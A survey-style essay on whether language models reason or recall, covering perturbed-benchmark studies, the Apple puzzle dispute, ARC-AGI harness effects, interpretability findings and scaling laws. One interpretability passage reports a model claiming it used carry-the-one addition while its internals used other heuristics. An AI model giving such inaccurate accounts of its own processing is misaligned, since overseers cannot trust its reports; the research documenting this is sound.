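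In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated the work and extended it to competition-level problems. For each original problem, a language model writes a question template, a generator that picks new values, and a short program that calculates the answer. "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" becomes a problem about any n apples and any smaller number k, and the program returns n − k. The program must first reproduce the known answer from the original values. It can then calculate answers for any number of new versions. Six auditors with doctoral-level scientific or technical training solved the 220 competition-level items without seeing the code, and accepted all of them.

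Sixteen models, all from 2025, then answered each original and each fresh problem five times. The most important problems came from the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students with 30 problems a year. Beyond-AIME is a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest AIME problems, but far fewer people have used it.

| Problems | Original version (%) | Fresh version (%) | Change (points) |
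|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy, very widely circulated) | 94.85 | 95.20 | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, little circulated) | 58.34 | 57.30 | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 (hard, in circulation for a shorter time) | 79.21 | 72.13 | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 (hard, widely circulated) | 84.46 | 70.25 | −14.21 |

Models no longer struggle when the numbers in grade-school problems are changed, so that part of the 2024 result applies only to older models. But all 16 models tested did worse on altered versions of AIME 2024 problems, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points. In one failure, the original problem involved a square grid, and the model still assumed a square in a version where that no longer applied.

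A drop alone would not show that familiarity had inflated the original scores, because competition writers choose their numbers with care and a program that picks new ones might make a problem messier. The Beyond-AIME problems, which serve as a control, got barely any harder after the same rewriting. If rewriting affects both collections equally, it does not explain 13.2 points of the AIME 2024 drop (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 16.4). Comparing the two AIME years relies on a weaker assumption, because the problems come from the same competition and the program changed them by similar amounts. The 2024 drop was about 7 points larger, which probably underestimates the effect of familiarity, since the 2025 problems had also been in circulation for a while. Cheng and colleagues got the same pattern when they had two other models write the templates.

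They call this familiarity rather than contamination, because confirming contamination would require inspecting the training data, which only the developers hold. As a cleaner test, they suggest running the same procedure on a competition that took place after every model's training data ended. If familiarity explains the drop, the drop should disappear.

The models still solved 70% of the fresh AIME 2024 problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly helps, and a system that had only memorised answers would have scored close to zero. The models can therefore usually carry out the right calculation on new values, but this result doesn't show that they could have found the method without having seen the original problem. Another part of the experiment provides some evidence on that. The template writer changed the calculation itself, and a judge (also a language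 model) picked the hardest of up to five results. Cheng and colleagues did this for 14 problems from one AIME 2024 paper. Accuracy fell sharply, from 84.91% to 58.57%, but well over half the answers were still right, even though nobody had set these problems before.

### Distraction and unfamiliar names

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, also tested the effect of irrelevant text, but on much more advanced problems. The test uses 60 graduate microeconomics problems, unpublished in their present form, each with a single checkable answer. Each problem also has a version with an added passage, typically 37 words long, that looks relevant but changes neither the answer nor the method. Akimitsu set both versions with and without a request for a full explanation, and 38 models answered each of the four resulting versions five times. Another model marked the answers, and a second marking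 model gave the same marks on 97.6% of a sample.

The models answered 58.7% of the clean problems correctly. Adding the irrelevant passage lowered their accuracy by 12.3 points on average. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it, the worst of them by 27.3 points, and the other improved by only 0.2. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not detectably reduce the drop caused by the passage. The wrong answers were also hard to spot, because they usually followed from the written reasoning, which contained an earlier mistake. The passage lowered accuracy most on the problems that the models had rated easiest, by 17.6 points in the easiest quarter compared with 6.1 in the hardest.

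Akimitsu says that reasoning ability confers no protection. Accuracy fell from 66.5% on the clean problems to 55.1% for the 17 models that reason by default, and from 44.3% to 30.4% for the five with no reasoning mode. The two losses, 11.4 and 13.9 points, are too close to distinguish in this experiment, though Akimitsu acknowledges that this does not prove them equal. Relative to their accuracy on the clean problems, the reasoning models lost 17% and the others lost 31%. That difference would amount to partial protection, but five models are too few to settle whether it is real.

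This experiment measures distractibility more than recall. Even the clean problems were new, at least in their wording, so a score of nearly 59% on them is hard to attribute to memorised answers. Akimitsu tested only models, so nobody knows how many economics students would have been misled by the same passages. Some might have been, because exam candidates learn to expect every sentence to be relevant.

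In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) removed familiar details instead of adding distracting ones. They took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each text with invented people, places, dates and figures, following rules that kept the text coherent. For example, if an article said that nine people were injured and five died out of fourteen casualties, the new numbers also had to add up. Each text contained everything needed to answer the questions, so a model that reasoned only from the text should have done equally well on the real and invented versions.

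None of the nine models did. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, they lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Across all the questions, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2026, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which means it made 1.78 times as many errors.

Tighidet and colleagues found that the models were not simply reciting facts about the real Apollo programme. When a model got a reasoning question about an invented text wrong, it gave the answer that was true of the real text only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiarity therefore helps in some subtler way, which they have not identified. They also tested an ordinary and a reasoning version of one small model. The reasoning version did 15 points better on the real texts and 12.6 points better on the invented ones, so its gap between the two was slightly wider.

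Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answers 92% of questions about people and events that never existed, which is hard to explain if models only recall. But made-up names also make it less accurate, so a high score may not measure reasoning alone.

### The Apple puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) took a different approach in *The Illusion of Thinking*, using puzzles they could enlarge one step at a time without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks. The models had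 to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small puzzles and beat ordinary LLMs on medium-sized ones, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Including the complete algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

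The best-known reply was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment for which Lawsen gives the model Claude Opus most of the credit. It makes three main objections:

- **Output length.** A Hanoi solution gets very long, and models sometimes stopped writing and said that they were doing so to keep the answer short. The simulator could not distinguish a model that was unable to go on from one that had stopped.
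- **Impossible puzzles.** With a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted them as failures.
- **Programs.** When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one. By Lawsen's own account there were too few trials for firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They dropped the impossible crossings and said their conclusion survived because most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. On length, they pointed out that models begin to fail at seven or eight disks. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens a move, and the models could write 64,000. The first mistake also typically came at around the 40th move. This is a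 good answer, because a model that stops early to save space leaves its list unfinished rather than making a wrong move near the beginning.

Random sampling might also have explained the failures. A model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so it may pick a poor one somewhere in a long answer. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always picks the most probable token. Its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsing at nine.

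They were unimpressed by the programs, arguing that the solution to Tower of Hanoi is so well known that it is probably in the training data, and that a student in an integration exam cannot demand to use software. They have a point, since recall would be enough to write out a famous program. But the same objection applies to their test, because a player who knows the rule for Hanoi needs care but no further insight to carry it out 255 times. The experiment shows that these models could not reliably follow a long procedure by hand, which matters, but it provides little evidence about whether they could have worked out the procedure.

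Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each setting. To address the question of answer length, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed at about eight disks. Performance got worse when two copies of the model took turns, and they often moved disks back and forth within the rules without making progress.

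The results for River Crossing were very different. With the impossible cases removed, Gemini could handle 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest case was five pairs and a three-person boat. The number of pairs is a poor guide to difficulty because a four-person boat allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair returns, and the steps repeat. With five pairs and a three-person boat, there are very few solutions, and no such routine leads to them.

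A second laboratory reproduced the failure on Tower of Hanoi. The failure on River Crossing was partly due to a mistake in the experiment, and it did not extend to the newer model. All the models in this dispute date from 2025 or earlier. Eight disks was a limit for them, and a new test would be needed to show whether current models have a limit and where it is.

### Do errors compound?

Tower of Hanoi is a convenient puzzle for examining LeCun's argument that long answers are bound to go wrong. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, since the player must move the N − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top. If each move is right with probability 0.999 and mistakes are never corrected, a ten-disk solution of 1,023 moves has a probability of 0.999^1,023, or about 36%, of being entirely right. With fifteen disks, the solution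 takes 32,767 moves and the probability falls to about six in a thousand trillion.

Now suppose that the model notices and repairs some of its mistakes before they do harm. If it catches 90% of them, the effective error rate falls from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand:

| Disks | Moves | No repair | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% | over 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% | 99% |
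| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | 4% | 72% |

With self-correction, a model's chance of finishing a task still falls exponentially as the task gets longer, but it can fall much more slowly. Suppose a model that doesn't correct itself fails a task of a given length about two times in three. If it caught 99% of its slips, it would usually finish a task 32 times as long.

The measurements fit neither version of the formula very well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, its accuracy per move was about 99.8%, and the formula predicts that it should have solved eight disks about two times in three. But almost all the solutions it tried in its reasoning for eight disks were wrong. With ten disks, it got through more than 100 moves before its first mistake, but with 12 it made one within 50. Its error rate per move must therefore have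 risen with the size of the puzzle. The collapse looks less like errors occurring at a steady rate than like the model losing track of the solution, so it is poor evidence for LeCun's mechanism, even though it supports his pessimism about the models of that time. Gemini's River Crossing results point the other way. A hundred pairs need up to 200 moves, which a system with 99% accuracy per move would complete only 13% of the time.

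Shojaee and colleagues also extracted the solutions that Claude tried in its reasoning before answering, which give some idea of how well it corrected itself. With five to seven disks, later attempts were right somewhat more often than earlier ones, so the model was recovering from mistakes. With eight or more, it hardly ever recovered. Writing a program avoids the problem, because the model has to get only a short piece of code right and a computer then makes the 32,767 moves without error. LeCun's argument is strongest for long chains of steps that neither the model nor anything else can check.

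### ARC-AGI and the question of the harness

Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, so he designed ARC-AGI from the start to make memory of little use. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. One rule is to cut out whatever lies inside the largest rectangle. Chollet made 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 of them private.

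No entry in the 2024 contest reached the score needed for the $600,000 prize. Soon afterwards, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on a new set of 100 puzzles, at an estimated cost of almost $5,000 per puzzle. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that by 2026 a Google model had scored 98% at 52 cents per puzzle.

To find out what such scores meant, Mitchell's group used ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles that each test a single basic idea, such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported scores of 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to o3 and two other reasoning models and asked them to state the rule as well as draw the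 grid. When people drew the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the other cases, the models' rule was either wrong or fitted the examples by accident. For example, if the rule is "keep the top object" and the top object happens to be the smallest in every example, a solver who keeps the smallest may get full marks without having found the intended rule.

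This is some evidence that the scores overstate the models' ability, but it is not conclusive, because a model's stated rule may differ from whatever produced its grid, and people are also sometimes bad at explaining how they solved a problem. The same result also means that the models had found the intended rule in most of the puzzles they solved, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they cannot abstract at all.

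Mitchell recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, whose subjects also can't be relied on to explain themselves. She says researchers should look for more mundane explanations of a success and design a control for each. They should also vary the questions in ways that shouldn't make them harder for people, and test people to confirm this. She and Martha Lewis did this with letter puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does pqrs become?" When they shuffled the order of the alphabet and told the solver the new order, people did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and some later GPT models did much worse.

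Mitchell also admires psychologists' willingness to look for flaws in one another's work. In 2007 a study reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another one up a hill. In 2012 a second group suspected that the infants just liked the way the climbing puppet bounced when it reached the top, and its results supported that explanation. The original researchers replied with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. The dispute over the Apple puzzles went through similar stages in a few months. As of August 2026, Mitchell still held that the field lacks adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, as she said in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

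Chollet and his colleagues have replaced their own test twice. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept the grids and made the puzzles harder. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small interactive environments without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal and how to reach it by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported that the best AI score at launch was about 0.5%. In July 2026 it reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported scores of both 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day.

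The scores differed because of the harness, the software around the model. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer. The higher one came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management features, which control what stays in the model's limited input during a long task. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with those of other models.

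Whether the harness counts as part of the system depends on what one wants to know. A customer, or someone worried about misuse, should count it, because nobody uses an agent without one. Someone comparing two companies' models should hold it fixed. Whether the model has general intelligence is a harder question, and the answer depends on what the harness contributes. If it just keeps good notes, it does for Astra roughly what a notebook does for a person, and the low score mostly reflects trouble keeping track of a long game. If it was built around games of this kind, then OpenAI has to some extent supplied the skill itself, which Chollet would call buying it, and the 99.9% is weaker evidence of how Astra would cope with something new. Running the same harness on long, unrelated tasks would help to show which it is.

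## What is found inside the models

A test can show that a model got the right answer, but it rarely shows how. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) borrows three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that runs the procedure. For an LLM, the procedure is the unknown part. Researchers can look for it because they can record every number a network computes and change any of them while it runs, which nobody can do with a human brain.

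### Reading a network and testing the reading

An LLM keeps a long list of numbers for each token it reads. The list passes through dozens of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Some parts of a layer copy information from one token's list to another's, while the rest work on one list at a time. After the last layer, the LLM converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

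Researchers can check whether the numbers contain some fact by training a probe, a simple program that tries to predict the fact from the numbers. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. An intervention can test whether it does. For *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) recorded a model's activity on one arithmetic problem, such as "21 + 17 =", then gave it another, such as "226 − 68 =". During the second problem, they replaced a single component's activity with its recorded activity from the first. If 158 became less likely as the answer and 38 more likely, that component mattered to the calculation.

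*How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (2024) describes interventions on two open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, as they solved logic problems. It reports evidence that particular circuits (small sets of connected components) were both necessary and sufficient for the reasoning, and that the two models reasoned in similar ways.

### A board the network never saw

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could predict the positions of the tiles from the network's internal activity. This result became a standard reply to the claim that models trained to predict sequences learn only surface statistics. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a probe's success depended on whether the researchers labelled the tiles by colour or relative to the player whose turn it was.

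Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, returned to Othello to test how networks trained on the game learn new tasks. They trained networks of five designs, including the transformer, the design behind LLMs, on 20 million games. The transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time. They then briefly retrained each network on made-up tasks whose answers depended only on the board position. A network that relies on the board position should give the same answer for two different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. The transformer scored 0.703 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and a network of the same design that had never been trained on Othello scored 0.708.

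Vafa and colleagues took a transformer that had been trained only to predict Othello moves and trained it further to draw the board. It often put tiles in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, because the original training had rewarded it for learning only enough of the board to predict moves. That training also helped in judging whether black or white had more tiles, where the transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without Othello training. It seems to have had a partial picture of the board that was more useful for some tasks than others.

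### From Dallas to Austin

An LLM is harder to interpret than an Othello network, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore built a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which their employer, Anthropic, released in 2024. The substitute imitates the original using 30 million "features". Few are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features strengthen or weaken which others. Since the graph describes the substitute, they treat it as a hypothesis about the original and test it by intervening in the original.

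One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence. But the graph showed intermediate steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital.
3. Together, these make "Austin" the most likely next word.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, it produced something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had simply stored the whole sentence, there would have been no Texas step to replace. They also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps,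 so the answer came partly from association.

The same method showed that Haiku, though it writes a word at a time, can choose a rhyme before it starts the line. Given a line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The method may have missed such features in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

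Some of the features also work across languages. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt. The model gave a suitable synonym in each language, although the replacement features had to be six times as active as normal.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also don't explain why the model draws information from some earlier tokens and not others. The graphs show that multi-step reasoning and planning sometimes happen inside a model, but they don't measure how often.

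### A shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for ideas that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a token's numbers at one layer affects the numbers after the last layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

Here h(ℓ, t) is the list of numbers for token t at layer ℓ, and h(final, t′) is the list after the last layer for the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand texts, so it reflects what a pattern of activity disposes the model to say in general rather than in one text. Multiplying a list by J_ℓ and converting the result into word scores in the usual way ranks the words the model is disposed to say, now or later.

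They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new pattern 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

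Gurnee and colleagues also considered whether the pattern for "spider" might already contain some trace of "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly. To check, they compared swapping the animals with swapping the numbers at different depths in the network. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the answer.

The model can also use a single pattern to answer different kinds of questions. When researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for each. Across 16 types of questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which the model may handle elsewhere or in a form the lens doesn't detect.

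Gurnee and colleagues compare this set of patterns to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes a small part of the brain's information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences. The patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity, and much of what the model does bypasses them. For example, when Sonnet read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, because that task did not depend on the pattern.

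They also suppressed the workspace as a whole by removing the ten most active patterns for each token. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected the model's ability to judge a text's sentiment or answer multiple-choice questions. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers attribute this to the model's ability to keep intermediate results in the text it writes instead of in the workspace. If they are right, this may partly explain why reasoning models benefit from writing out their steps.

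The lens finds only concepts that a single token can name, and little of its output from the first third of the network makes sense. Anthropic was also studying its own models, though it invited comments from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. They write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but that is far from an independent check of the main results.

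### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Some mechanisms inside models are less orderly than the route from Dallas to Austin. Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in four open-weight models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B. Using the interventions described above, they isolated a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on short sums. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were mainly responsible for producing the answer.

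Each of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers, and they did not carry out anything like the column method taught in school. One, for example, was active for subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raised the score of 158 a little, and together they gave it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this sort. They call the result a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor a table of memorised sums.

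The 96% figure applies only to sums the model had answered correctly, with numbers no higher than 1,000. A bag of heuristics can work well within that range. The column method works for numbers of any length, but a neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with twelve-digit numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, so the two partial results gave the correct answer.

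The features for "6 plus 9" were also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced those features with the ones for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The model had learned to apply a narrow rule even where the text contained no written sum.

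### What the model says it did

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation showed the same estimate and rule about last digits as before, with no sign of the column method. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from explanations people had written, and separately learned to do addition as training adjusted its weights.

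This is one example from one fairly old model, but it gives a concrete reason to doubt that models always used the rules they stated for the ConceptARC puzzles.

Models' reports about themselves are sometimes well founded, however. Gurnee and colleagues inserted a concept such as "lightning" into Sonnet's activity while it read a question about whether it noticed an implanted thought. In most trials, the model named the right concept. Models may be able to report some of what is in the workspace but not how the rest of the network works. In Haiku, whatever produced the explanation may not have had access to the addition features.

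### Orbits without gravity

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict planetary orbits would arrive at anything like Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler described these orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to many problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

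Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. When they retrained it on a few of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then retrained it to predict the strength of the force, using 10,000 solar systems, and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. On five different samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all nonsensical, and three of them did not include distance. The search found Newton's law every time when it was given the answers of a much simpler program that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

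They also tried a small version of the test on three LLMs from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path and ten values of the force on it, with no hint that the values were forces, and had to predict the rest. Most of the results were poor. The masses were constant within each solar system, so the values fell with the square of the distance, a pattern that a person could find from the ten examples with a calculator. Training on text that contained plenty of Newtonian physics did not ensure that the models would use it on an unlabelled table.

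Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of the orbit network's failure on its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. The network started training with no information about which intervals were next to each other, and a probe showed that it never learned an accurate map of space. Without one, it could hardly have found a law that depends on distance.

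Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see and used probes to look for two kinds of quantity:

| Positions visible | Fit for force (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

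The network given a long history of positions represented ellipses, as Kepler did, and the one given a short history represented forces. The longer history gave better predictions, so training only for prediction would not favor Newton's forces over Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues got forces by restricting the history to suit Newton's equations, in which the next position depends only on the previous two. They used probes without interventions, so their results show that the quantities were present but do not show that the networks used them.

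These experiments weaken the argument that prediction can never produce a model of how the world works, because an ellipse is a model of an orbit. But they show that accurate prediction is poor evidence that a network has found the underlying cause.

### What remains of "only matching patterns"

The Dallas example shows that one model can use both intermediate steps and a shortcut to reach the same answer. The claim that LLMs only match patterns therefore needs to be more specific. If it means that a model finds the nearest text it has stored and copies what came next, the swaps refute it in the cases where they worked, because a copied sentence about Dallas would not turn into a correct one about Sacramento.

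If the claim means that models apply many narrow rules, it describes their arithmetic well. But narrow rules can combine to solve problems whose answers were never stored, so this version of the claim does not imply that models must fail on anything new. Keller and Eisenmann argue that the usual case for dismissing LLMs rests on the misconception that optimising for a simple objective can produce only simple processes. The orbit networks also had a simple training objective, and what they learned depended heavily on their design.

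Nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour comes from shortcuts, because current methods explain too little of it and researchers tend to publish the cases they can explain. A mixture of shortcuts and more general methods would fit the results of the controlled tests, in which models usually lost some accuracy but kept most of it when the details of a problem changed. Researchers could test this explanation by tracing how the same model answers a familiar problem and an altered version, and checking whether a shortcut that contributed to the first answer is missing from the second.

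## Whether scale produces general capability

According to the scaling view, future models will gain general capability if developers train larger networks on more data with more computing power, even if nobody first works out what intelligence is. Experiments on a finished model show only what one round of training produced.

### Where the view comes from

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave this view its slogan in his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that improve with more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. In chess, programs built on human understanding of the game lost to a machine that searched vast numbers of positions, and he described similar results in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because building in human knowledge helps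 at first and satisfies the researcher, but later holds the system back. He named search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows, but did not discuss LLMs.

A year later Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how prediction improves as language models grow. They used the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. The loss fell as a power law in model size, data and computing power, so each tenfold increase cut it by about the same fraction. Some of these trends held over more than seven powers of ten. Within a wide range, the network's width and depth had little effect on the loss.

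Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI then trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They had not set out to teach arithmetic to GPT-3 or to a smaller version with 13 billion weights. Shown some solved sums, GPT-3 got nearly all two-digit additions right and about 80% of three-digit ones, while the smaller version got only about half of the two-digit ones right.

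In "The Scaling Hypothesis", an essay on GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that a network first reduces its errors by learning spelling, then grammar, then common facts. Once it has learned these, it can predict better only by doing things like following an argument or keeping track of what each character in a story knows. If he is right, even a small further fall in loss may require a large gain in understanding. Kaplan and colleagues' measurements show that the loss falls, but not whether this requires such a gain.

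### What the formula predicts

Developers have a fixed budget, so they need to know how to divide it between a bigger model and more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

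Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times bigger but use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computing power as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla did better on most tests. Developers now often train small models on far more data than this rule prescribes because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the rule minimises the loss for a given amount of training computation without counting the computation needed to run the model afterwards.

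In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the coloured dots in a published chart and found that the formula, with its original constants, fitted them badly. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 caused much of the misfit. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

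Suppose a developer now makes both Chinchilla and its training data ten times larger. Computing cost is roughly proportional to N × D, so the new model costs about a hundred times as much to train. The formula gives:

| Part of the loss | Published constants: Chinchilla | Published constants: tenfold | Corrected constants: Chinchilla | Corrected constants: tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
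| Limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

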